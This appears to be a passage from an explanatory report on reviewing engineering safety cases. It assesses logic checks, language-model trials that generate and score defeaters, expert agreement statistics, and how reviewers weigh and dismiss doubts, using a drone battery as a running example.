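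Experience may also matter. In the 1998 Maryland experiment, reviewers with little or moderate experience found more faults with perspectives than without, but highly experienced reviewers showed no significant difference. A safety assessor with twenty years in the job may already have procedures that work better than a newly taught one.

The experiments agree most about meetings, which produced no net gain in faults found. At Lucent, teams discovered 5.0 per cent of all faults during the meeting, but left off their list 6.7 per cent that a member had found beforehand. The difference was not statistically significant. For the students the figures were 3.9 and 7.2 per cent. The Bari and Strathclyde experiments also found no net gain. Porter and Votta suspect that some reviewers let others talk them out of a real fault and some forgot what they had found, and that this could be worse in industry,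 where one or two weeks may pass between the reading and the meeting.

These meetings had a narrower purpose than a review of a safety argument. The teams only had to compile a list, and the specification's authors weren't there to answer criticism. People reviewing a safety argument also have to decide what to do about each doubt, and they can combine doubts, as the pilot and the mechanic did with the landing reserve and the old battery. The experiments therefore don't show that such sessions are a waste of time, but they do support collecting everyone's written doubts before discussion starts and checking the final record against them for any that are missing.

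## What can software and language models find?

Greenwell's two readers agreed completely on only one kind of flaw, the argument that a whole is safe because its parts are. A program could look for that pattern in every step of a safety case, but someone must first write the argument in a form the program can process. Ordinary diagram software records which boxes support which, but it treats the sentence inside each box as a string of characters.

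### Checks that need no language model

Yuan and colleagues translate those sentences into predicate logic, a notation for stating properties of things and relations between them. "System x is safe" becomes isSafe(system(x)). To choose a vocabulary, they read the safety case for the whole European airspace and counted its most frequent terms, such as "hazard", "software" and "probability". They then worked out how a program could deal with six fallacies. The last column of the table gives the question that a person still has to answer for each check.

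| Fallacy | What the program does | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to improper authority | Looks up the cited standard or body in a database of fields of expertise | Is the database right? |
| Ambiguous language | Makes authors choose between isSafe, isReliable and so on | Did the author choose the right one? |
| Faulty analogy | Finds "x is like y and y is safe, so x is safe" with no statement that the differences are minor | Are the differences minor? |
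| Circular argument | Traces whether a claim reappears among its own supports | Do two claims with different symbols mean the same? |
| Fallacious composition | Finds "every part is safe, so the whole is safe" with no statement about interactions | Do the parts interact? |
| Confusing necessary and sufficient conditions | Finds "safe under condition c, so safe" | Does condition c always hold? |

If the author adds a statement that the parts don't interact, the warning about composition disappears, even if the statement is false. The check is still useful, because a reviewer can now question a claim that was missing before.

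Yuan and colleagues left ten other fallacies for later, including red herrings, hasty generalisation and omission of key evidence. Greenwell's readers found 43 distinct flaws in the two air traffic cases, and 31 are of kinds this method doesn't cover. Ten of the other 12 concern ambiguous language, which the notation discourages but doesn't detect. The team added fallacy detection to the review software DiaSAR but acknowledge they haven't evaluated it adequately. They suggest running it on Greenwell's three safety cases, but one of those supplied the vocabulary, so good results on that case would be weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

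In logic programming, a related approach, an engineer writes the argument as facts and rules, and a program works backwards from a claim to check whether the facts support it. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) reports that Murugesan and others have used this to analyse the meaning of safety cases automatically. *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues) summarises a method by Groza and others in which software first checks whether the evidence agrees with a formal model of the system, then lists the claims that have no verified evidence.

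Applied to the drone, logic makes an engineer say which battery each percentage refers to. Let C₁ be the full capacity of today's battery and C₂ that of the batteries in the flight logs:

charge = 0.90 × C₁

consumption = 0.60 × C₂

A program can't derive from this that the charge is enough until somebody adds the assumption that the original argument left out, which is that C₁ is more than two-thirds of C₂. But an engineer who hasn't noticed the difference may write the same C in both lines, and the program will then accept the argument. It will also accept the argument if the battery is loose, because the formulas don't cover how the battery is fastened.

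Ikhwantri and Marijan train a neural network, rather than using logic, to predict which elements of a safety case should be linked. The network learns from the diagrams of existing safety cases. In tests on real cases, when given one real link and one false one, it ranked the real one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers could use low scores for existing links to decide where to look, but Ikhwantri and Marijan stress that their tool doesn't assess the quality of an argument.

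### What does it cost to formalise an argument?

Engineers write safety cases in ordinary sentences, and translating hundreds of them into logic by hand is a lot of work. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) tested whether Google's language model Gemini Pro could do the translation. He gave the model 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases and asked it to rewrite each one as a subject, a verb and an object. The model then turned each result back into English to compare with the original.

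| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

In one of the 36, the translation shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities", and in others it dropped a qualifying clause. Qualifiers matter a lot in safety claims, since "enough charge above 10 degrees" doesn't mean the same as "enough charge".

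If each translation has an independent 13 per cent chance of altering a claim, an argument with five claims has about an even chance of containing at least one altered claim. Translating the claims back into English doesn't catch every error. Some of the originals were titles without a verb, such as one mentioning a threat assessment. If the model supplies "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the English version will repeat the error and may look plausible.

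Bloomfield suggests rejecting incomplete sentences before translation and using a richer format than three-part statements. He also suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise may need a reviewer's attention, in which case some failed translations would be useful.

### How to ask a language model for doubts

A language model can work on the original sentences, so nobody has to formalise them. Researchers proposed using one to find defeaters in 2023, in *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*. In outline, the procedure has five steps:

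1. Choose one element of the argument: a claim, an item of evidence or an inference.
2. Supply context, such as the sub-claims, the evidence and a description of the system and its operating domain.
3. Ask for doubts in a fixed format. Viger's team at the University of Toronto asks what is wrong, where in the argument it is, and why it matters.
4. Filter the answers. An ordinary program can remove any that cite an element that doesn't exist. Someone then merges duplicates and drops doubts that couldn't make the claim false.
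5. Pass the rest to an engineer, who checks each one and records the decision.

The second step limits what the model can find. The table shows which doubts about the battery claim the model would have enough information to raise, though it may still not raise them.

| The model receives | Doubts it could raise |
|---|---|
| Only the claim that the drone has enough charge | Unless a headwind drains the battery faster |
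| The three-step argument too | Unless "60 per cent" refers to newer batteries than today's |
| The flight logs too | Unless every logged flight took place in summer |
| The maintenance records too | Unless the propellers have changed since the logged flights |

### CoDefeater: GPT-3.5

Gohar and Lutz published the first trial in 2024, using GPT-3.5. They told the model to "act as an expert safety analyst responsible for finding defeaters" and to "Find all the unique defeaters for each claim". They gave it no examples and no information about the systems, and presented each claim separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

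The claims came from two safety cases with reference lists of defeaters. CERN's machine protection case had 61 claims and 103 defeaters, and the team's own drone battery fragment had six claims and 20 defeaters. Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with these lists. In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15 per cent.

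These figures measure how much of each list the model covered. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many doubts the model produced in total, so it's unclear how many useless ones an engineer would have to read for each useful one. Asking for "all" defeaters encourages long answers, which have more chances of matching something on the list. Some answers were redundant or far-fetched, including doubts about budget constraints.

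The model missed 17 defeaters. Some required information about the system that it didn't have, and it also had difficulty with those that challenged an unstated assumption. One of CERN's claims treats a 10 MHz signal as the sign that the beams may continue. One reference defeater is that another signal of similar frequency could be mistaken for it. The model's answers never addressed whether this was the right signal to monitor. The drone argument similarly assumes that a full battery today holds as much as a full battery in the logs. The model couldn't have questioned that assumption from the top claim alone, because the claim includes no percentages.

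Repeated requests for more doubts about the drone battery produced the missed waypoint and four others that Gohar and Lutz judged feasible:

- A component on board fails and drains the battery.
- An emergency elsewhere forces the drone to fly for longer.
- The drone uses extra power trying to recover a lost GPS signal.
- It has to keep dodging something, for example birds that attack it.

All five are ways of using more charge than planned, so they fall under the guideword "more". But the guideword doesn't mention birds, and Gohar and Lutz hadn't thought of them, even though birds attack drones quite often. Probably the best argument for using a model is that it was trained on a great deal of text about things that go wrong, including things outside a team's experience. However, all five are causes that a hazard analysis should list, and none is a doubt about the evidence.

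### GPT-4 Turbo, with and without help

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues first tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, on the notation of eliminative argumentation and reported that it understood the notation very well. They then gave it nine fragments of real safety cases, eight from CERN and one from a Canadian air traffic control system, which together had 20 reference defeaters.

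The team gave the model each fragment as text, with rules for the three kinds of defeater and an instruction to reason step by step. They tried four versions of this prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without background on the system. They measured how closely the answers matched the reference defeaters in wording and meaning. Two assessors also rated each answer from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

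| Measure | Neither | Example only | Background only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text (1 is best) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Overlapping phrases (1 is best) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Similar meaning (1 is best) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Reasonableness (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 4.72 | 2.94 | 4.00 | 3.89 |

The answers produced with neither kind of help scored highest for matching text and second highest for similar meaning, but the assessors rated them close to unreasonable. Automatic similarity scores are therefore a poor substitute for reading the answers, because a doubt can reuse the words of a reference defeater, such as "beam permit" and "signal", and still make no sense.

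Giving the model one example helped a lot. Giving it background on the system lowered most of the scores, which is surprising because some of GPT-3.5's misses had seemed to come from not knowing the system. The background may have distracted the model or led it to raise sound doubts that were not on the list, although the assessors' ratings are evidence against the second explanation. With nine fragments, the difference could also be due to chance. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues call the quality of the results moderate, and even the best version was only "moderately reasonable".

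### 171 doubts and eight practitioners

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate 171 doubts about two industrial safety cases. One case was CERN's, and the other, with 317 elements, covered a car's adaptive cruise control. The model was from OpenAI's GPT series, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. The developers of each case confirmed 25 per cent of the doubts as reasonable.

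*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reproduces two of the doubts with their scores. Each part of a doubt could score 0 (missing), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable), though the reviewers often disagreed about the scores.

| Doubt | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: nobody has analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine-learning system, so its failures may be hard to predict or prevent | 1 | 0 | 2 |
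| CERN: the argument relies entirely on the beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous beam, and they could fail | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first doubt would apply to almost any product with a learned component, and it isn't tied to a particular claim. The second is about a specific claim, so an engineer can look for a backup to the monitors.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk on the same project, Viger (2025) reports that about 52 per cent of the doubts were concrete in all three parts and about 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Since the developers confirmed only 25 per cent of the doubts, many of the concrete ones must have been mistaken or already answered.

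If 25 per cent of the doubts are good, an engineer reads 171 to find about 43. At two minutes each, this takes under six hours, or about eight minutes per good doubt. That is little time, provided the engineer still reads carefully near the end of the list.

In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases. They found the doubts it generated clear and easy to review, and added about 32 per cent of them to their cases. About 23 per cent of the doubts in the study came only from people and about 30 per cent only from the model. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

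If the two percentages refer to the same total, people found 70 of every 100 doubts and the model increased that by 43 per cent. A second person can add a similar proportion. In Greenwell's study, the flaws found by reader B increased reader A's list by 40 per cent for the whole-airspace case and 25 per cent for the separation case, with the repeated flaw counted once. The flaws found by A increased B's lists by much more. The studies used different documents and definitions, so they don't show whether a model or a second reader is better. The model's contribution isn't obviously larger than a colleague's, but it is much quicker to get.

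The same figures show what a team would lose by relying on the model alone. They would miss 23 of every 100 doubts.

### Graydon and Lehman's objections

Graydon and Lehman's critique, presented in May 2025, covered 14 works on language models and safety cases, six of which proposed generating defeaters. Eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked. Some of these studies asked a model questions about a notation, but the answers are in online manuals, and answering correctly doesn't show that a model can judge an argument. Others checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written, as the trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo did.

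A model may just be repeating its training data, since many of the examples come from papers published before its training ended. This clearly affects the GPT-4 Turbo trial. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge that all nine fragments were published in 2023 and that the model's training data ran into that year. They reply that they converted the fragments into a new text format, but a model that had read the defeaters could probably still recognise the system. Repetition is less of a concern for CoDefeater, because Gohar and Lutz had only recently written the drone fragment and the model did about as well on it as on CERN's.

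Graydon and Lehman also call the examples toys, because real safety work involves much that a short academic example leaves out. The CERN and cruise control cases are fairly large, with several hundred elements each. But GPT-3.5 received one claim at a time and GPT-4 Turbo received fragments, so neither trial tested whether a model can find a problem that spans two distant branches. The old battery and the landing reserve are such a problem, because each alone leaves enough charge but the two together do not.

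Their third objection is about what the model should be compared with. If a model has merely absorbed common patterns of defeaters, a team could give engineers the same patterns as a checklist, and none of these trials compared the two. The practitioner study is the best evidence for the tools, because people at work chose to use some of the doubts, which is harder to explain by training data. But it had no group that used a checklist or worked with a second colleague, and no list of known flaws. It shows that practitioners thought some of the doubts were worth adding, but not that the safety cases became better than they would have been with another method.

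The two sides also disagree about what happens when a model is wrong. Viger argues that a false doubt only makes engineers more cautious, since the model produces questions, not conclusions. That is true of any single doubt. Graydon and Lehman worry that the engineer's job changes from thinking of problems to supervising a machine that suggests them. Nobody knows how well people do this, and it may tempt them to take shortcuts. A team that receives 40 plausible doubts may feel that it has searched thoroughly and stop there, which would create false confidence even if the model's output contained no false statements.

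A wrong answer from a language model can look plausible. Graydon and Lehman report that a Google search on safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, produced an AI summary about personal protective equipment. The summary correctly described claims and evidence, then gave advice on masks and gloves. An engineer would notice this mistake immediately, but might not notice if a model raised a doubt about an unfamiliar subsystem and named the wrong sensor.

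### Does a second model help?

Bloomfield used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to generate defeaters for claims from the report of the Hardens project, which relied on formal models of its software. He then sorted pairs of defeaters, one from each chatbot, into identical doubts, general and specific versions of the same doubt, and different doubts. In one pair, ChatGPT's defeater was that too much abstraction in model checking could hide real defects, while Gemini's specified the particular model that might be too abstract. Gemini's list also included doubts about the logic of the safety case and the security of the system, and ChatGPT's included misunderstandings between the people involved and false confidence caused by tools.

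He also applied the fish-tagging estimate to the two lists. It gave a total of about 70 doubts using the full lists and about 30 using only each model's top 20. Bloomfield calls these figures speculative and not meaningful, partly because the two models learned from much of the same text. They are therefore likely to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although they found the class it belonged to. An engineer might have found it by asking of each general doubt, "which one, in this system?", but that takes knowledge the models lacked.

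He found the exchange with the models useful for understanding the project and also "somewhat addictive". Because almost anything can be a defeater, a long list can hide the important ones and replace the team's own thinking. He regards that thinking as part of the purpose of a safety case, since a team that has struggled with the argument understands its system better. A team could keep this benefit by writing its own list before looking at the model's, which is also how the practitioners found the tool most useful.

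### Language models as reviewers

Finding doubts is only one part of a review. Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash carry out all four of Kelly's steps, from understanding an argument to trying to defeat it. The models reviewed four published cases of 24 to 76 elements: a lane-keeping system, a component of a self-driving car, a pump for pain medication, and a security case for a messaging server. Using three styles of instruction and five repetitions, the study produced 960 reviews.

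Each review included a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Every model's average score was between 2.5 and 3.75, so the models seemed to rate the cases as mediocre overall, but their scores for individual cases didn't match. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and is 0 at chance level, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low when most scores are close together, as they were here, so the models may differ less than this suggests. Even so, a team shouldn't give much weight to one model's score.

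The written comments were more useful than the scores. One of the researchers rated how informative each review was, again from 1 (best) to 5. Reviews averaged around 3 when the model had no set procedure, and between 1.1 and about 2 when it was instructed to name an issue, explain it and suggest a fix. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four overall, pointed out that the pump's safety case claims "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" without supporting evidence. This is a serious gap, but a simple program that lists unsupported claims would also find it.

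All four models sometimes made things up, such as elements that weren't in the case. They also missed simple errors. For example, two claims in the pump's case have the same label, which the notation forbids, and the models sometimes failed to list all such duplicates even when told to. A few lines of code would find every one. It makes sense to leave labels, missing links and circles to ordinary software and use the language model for questions about meaning.

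Yu and colleagues had no list of known flaws in the four cases, so they can't say what share of the flaws the models found. They conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

Language models might also help after a system changes. If the operator fits a heavier camera to the drone, for example, somebody has to find every claim that this affects, including those in distant branches of the argument. Viger's team asks a model to list the affected elements and explain why. Early results were good for tightly constrained updates, such as replacing one standard pattern of argument throughout a case, and the team is still testing wider changes. The main risk is that the model omits an affected claim, because an engineer who trusts the list will never check that claim. Trials of this use are scarce. Gohar and colleagues noted in June 2026 that most work on finding defeaters concentrates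 on the first version of a safety case and pays little attention to audits and maintenance.

### What about newer models?

No trial of defeater-finding with a model released in 2026 seems to be public. The models in the reviewing study date from 2024 and early 2025, and Bloomfield's comparison was informal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are much older, so their figures are a poor guide to what a current model would find. A newer model would probably invent fewer elements and could process a whole safety case at once. It may also generate challenges to unstated assumptions more often, but nobody appears to have measured this.

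Repeating the old trials wouldn't settle the matter, because the answers are now public. Gohar and Lutz have published the drone fragment with its reference defeaters, and Viger's team has published all 171 doubts with the reviewers' assessments. Both may be in the training data of newer models. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues plan to use fragments that aren't publicly available, but safety cases are often confidential, so researchers will need a company that is willing to share one.

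## Who decides whether a proposed defeater is a good one?

Anyone can lengthen a list of defeaters by adding vague ones. Viger's example is the doubt that some unconsidered factor might undermine a claim in the safety case for a car's cruise control. The same doubt applies to every safety case. It takes seconds to write, and an engineer could never finish investigating it. Counting defeaters gives it the same weight as a doubt that would ground a drone.

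A vague doubt can also stall a whole safety case. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported until somebody has dealt with the doubt. They allow vague doubts because a suspicion can be the start of a real finding, and somebody can sharpen or dismiss it later. If a mechanic writes that something about the battery bothers her, a colleague can ask her what she has noticed. The rule is harder to follow when a language model writes a hundred doubts in a few minutes.

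### What, where and why

Viger's team scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each doubt as 0 (missing), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). The table gives illustrative scores on the same scale for three doubts about the drone's battery.

| Doubt | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something about the battery may have been overlooked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The logged flights used new batteries and today's is old. This affects the step that compares 90 with 60, because 90 per cent of an old battery may be less than 60 per cent of a new one | 2 | 2 | 2 |
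| Nobody has calibrated the monitor since the operator bought it. This affects the step from the reading to the charge, because the reading may be too high | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the file contains last week's calibration certificate, the third doubt is false but still gets a perfect score. Viger calls this kind of informativeness "necessary but not sufficient".

The test can also undervalue a good doubt. The battery argument has no step about how the battery is fastened, so a reviewer who worries that it may come loose has no obvious claim to name under "where". The best answer is probably the top claim, which a strict rater might mark as generic.

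Several people may therefore have to judge the same doubt. Any careful reader can tell whether it is specific, but only someone who knows the system can tell whether it is true. If it is true and nobody can fix the problem, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide what to do.

### Do two experts give the same scores?

Two safety experts scored the doubts separately. Rohlinger and colleagues measured how well they agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

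κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of doubts that both experts scored the same, and pₑ is the share expected to match if each expert kept their own totals of 0s, 1s and 2s but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Take the "why" scores for the cruise control. The experts agreed on 42 of 75 doubts, so pₒ is 0.56. The first gave one 0, nineteen 1s and fifty-five 2s, and the second gave one 0, twenty-four 1s and fifty 2s. Chance agreement is therefore:

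pₑ = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² ≈ 0.57

κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The estimate of agreement is uncertain because it is based on only 75 doubts, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.28 to 0.24.

| Part | Cruise control (75 doubts) | CERN (97 doubts) |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
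| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed most on "where" in both cases, probably because it is fairly easy to see whether a doubt names a claim. For the cruise control's "why", at least 31 of the 33 disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, so the experts differed mainly over whether a reason was generic or specific.

As with the language models' reviews, kappa is low partly because the scores are so alike. In the CERN case the experts agreed on 63 per cent of the "why" scores and still reached a kappa of only 0.15. But this doesn't explain the cruise control result, because two experts with the same totals who agreed as often as possible would have reached about 0.84.

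The disagreement matters if a team wants to keep only the doubts with a 2 for "why". The first expert would keep 55 of the 75 and the second 50. Given these totals and the 42 agreements, they would have 36 or 37 in common, about the same as the 37 expected if they picked at random. A team that requires both experts to approve would therefore keep about half of the list, while a team that requires only one would keep 68 or 69 doubts, nearly twice as many.

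Gohar and Lutz reported a much higher kappa, 0.81, in their trial of GPT-3.5, but their two raters had an easier judgement to make. They decided whether each answer matched a defeater on the reference list. A rater can judge how similar "the monitor may be faulty" is to "unless the battery monitor is not calibrated" without asking whether either is a sensible doubt about this drone. The 0.81 shows that the raters could recognise a match, but not that the doubts were good. Similarly, Viger's lower figures don't show that his doubts were bad.

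### A program that scores doubts

Rohlinger and colleagues see the experts' disagreement as a reason to let a program do the scoring. Theirs works as follows:

1. They take the doubts on which both experts agreed about "what" and "why", and add three disputed ones so that rare scores are represented. This gives 74 examples.
2. BERT, an older language model from Google, turns the text of each doubt into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
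3. A first classifier learns to predict the score from these numbers.
4. A second classifier combines the first one's output with four features of the argument's structure: whether the doubt names an element of the safety case, how closely its text resembles that element, how closely it resembles the chain of claims above the element, and how closely it resembles the safety case as a whole.
5. They test the result on 92 doubts whose scores the experts disputed.

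They report an average F1 of 0.84, where a perfect program would get 1. For a given score, F1 combines precision, the share of doubts given that score that deserve it, with recall, the share of doubts deserving that score that get it.

It is odd to measure accuracy on doubts that have no agreed score. Rohlinger and colleagues call the 0.84 a general match against both raters but don't explain how they counted matches. Their figures are consistent with accepting a score if either expert gave it, so when one expert says 1 and the other says 2, both answers would count as correct. When the program is compared with one expert at a time, its F1 falls to between 0.43 and 0.69.

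The simplest version of the program, which uses only the text, scored 0.86 for both "what" and "why" on the CERN doubts, and none of the more elaborate versions beat that. Its detailed results are what one would expect if it gave every doubt a 2. The version that scored 0.84 gave nearly every doubt a 2, as this count of 2s on the disputed doubts shows.

| Disputed doubts | First expert | Second expert | Program |
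|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, what (42) | 23 | 27 | 36 |
| Cruise control, why (42) | 27 | 22 | 40 |
| CERN, what (50) | 23 | 42 | 47 |
| CERN, why (50) | 29 | 34 | 46 |

A filter that passes 92 per cent of the disputed scores won't save an engineer much reading.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program improved agreement by about 40 per cent. On the disputed "why" scores for the cruise control, the experts' kappa with each other is −0.50, while the program's is −0.09 with one expert and 0.10 with the other. The experts' figure is so low because the test set consists of doubts on which they disagreed. Random scores would also look like an improvement, since their kappa with each expert would be about 0.

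A more basic problem with training on agreed scores is that the experts agreed on the cruise control's "why" no more often than chance predicts, so many of the agreed scores may be coincidences. Even real agreement would show only that two people found a doubt specific, not that it was true. It would be better to predict the developers' verdicts, although a program that sees only the wording and the diagram would often lack the facts to do so. The features based on resemblance could also count against the most useful doubts, because a worry about the battery's fastening resembles nothing in an argument that never mentions it.

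The program handles "where" with a simple search for references to numbered elements. On the disputed doubts, its kappa with the experts was between 0.27 and 0.40, similar to or higher than the experts' kappa with each other (0.33 for the cruise control and 0.16 for CERN). But it gives a 0 to any doubt that describes the place in words. That happened to 19 of the 42 cruise control doubts, while one expert gave a 0 to ten of the 42 and the other to one. A team could use the search to send doubts back to have a claim number added, but shouldn't use it to delete them.

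When two experts disagree about a doubt, a third score does little to settle it. If a pilot calls a doubt generic and a mechanic calls it specific, the mechanic may know about a fault the pilot has never seen. Asking her takes a few minutes and may produce a better version of the doubt.

### What does each mistake cost?

A reviewer can go wrong by pursuing a false doubt or by dismissing a real one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of checking costs £80, a lost drone costs £20,000, and ignoring a real doubt leads to a lost drone one time in ten. Dismissing a real doubt then costs £2,000 on average, so an hour's check pays for itself if the doubt has more than a 4 per cent chance of being right. Developers confirmed 25 per cent of the doubts in Viger's study, and at that rate it would make sense to check every doubt on the list.

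The share of criticisms that must be relevant to justify changing how people work depends on the stakes. GiveWell, which researches charities, uses chatbots to criticise its own work and guesses that about 30 per cent of the criticisms are now relevant. It calls this a meaningful improvement but not enough to change how its researchers work. An airline might reasonably change its working practices at the same percentage.

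Viger's argument that false doubts only make engineers more cautious depends on engineers having time to check them all. Checking 171 doubts for an hour each takes more than four working weeks. An engineer who has one week gets 14 minutes for each and will dismiss some real doubts in a hurry, so enough false doubts can cause this more serious mistake.

A wrong dismissal is also harder to discover than a false doubt. A false doubt usually comes to light when somebody investigates it, but people rarely look again at a doubt they have crossed off. At CERN, the wrongly dismissed doubts came to light only because senior experts went through the whole list again. A team without that much expert time could have a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissed doubts. If she reopens two out of 20, about a tenth of the other dismissals are probably wrong too, though with such a small sample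 the true share could easily be a quarter.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that the order of checks can also save time. Suppose the drone's operator has two doubts to check. A new bench test of the battery takes eight hours and has a 10 per cent chance of confirming a problem. Reading the landing software's settings takes one hour and has a 50 per cent chance. If either problem would send the argument back to its author, starting with the bench test takes 8.9 hours on average (8 + 0.9 × 1), while starting with the settings takes 5 (1 + 0.5 × 8).

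### Dismissing a doubt or living with it

In Assurance 2.0 the burden of proof is on whoever wants to dismiss a doubt. Reviewers develop a smaller case from the doubt, and that case has to show with its own evidence that the doubt is false. Other reviewers can then challenge the smaller case. A refuted doubt no longer affects the safety case, but the team can keep it on file for the next person who has the same worry. Gohar and colleagues add that an auditor can learn as much from rejected doubts as from accepted ones.

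People often mistake a partial answer to a defeater for a complete one, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' example of an electric light. An electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that each of them could work now and fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. This answers only a third of the objection, since the switch or the wiring could still fail, so the claim that the light is fine remains unsupported. The same applies if a reviewer doubts that the battery holds as much energy as the monitor suggests. Confirming one cause, such as cold, is enough to sustain the doubt, but the author has to rule out cold, age and poor calibration to refute it.

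In eliminative argumentation, each branch ends in a symbol called a terminator. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* includes terminators among the notation's five components. One terminator, "Assumed OK", is a quicker way to finish a branch because it marks a doubt that the authors regard as obviously resolved. This is sensible for trivial doubts, which would otherwise each need evidence. But the Nimrod's safety team might well have thought that a fleet with 30 years of flying was obviously safe, so a second person should check what the authors have assumed.

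Some doubts can't be refuted or fixed. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask developers to have identified the doubts and to be confident that any that remain wouldn't change the decision. Each remaining doubt is a residual risk, and somebody has to write down why it is tolerable, given how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In *Certus* (2025), a language for recording confidence in safety cases, a reviewer can have low confidence in a doubt, meaning that it isn't very credible but can't be ruled out. The doubt then lowers confidence in the claim instead of blocking it.

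The written reasons need to be read together, because the logic of Assurance 2.0 treats an accepted residual risk as false, just like a refuted doubt. A top claim with ten accepted risks therefore looks the same as one with none, although confidence is calculated separately. Two accepted risks can also use up the same margin, as the old battery and the landing reserve did. A manager could accept the risk of a monitor that reads slightly high, then accept the risk of a headwind the next day, each for good reasons. A drone that meets both on one flight might still land before it gets home.
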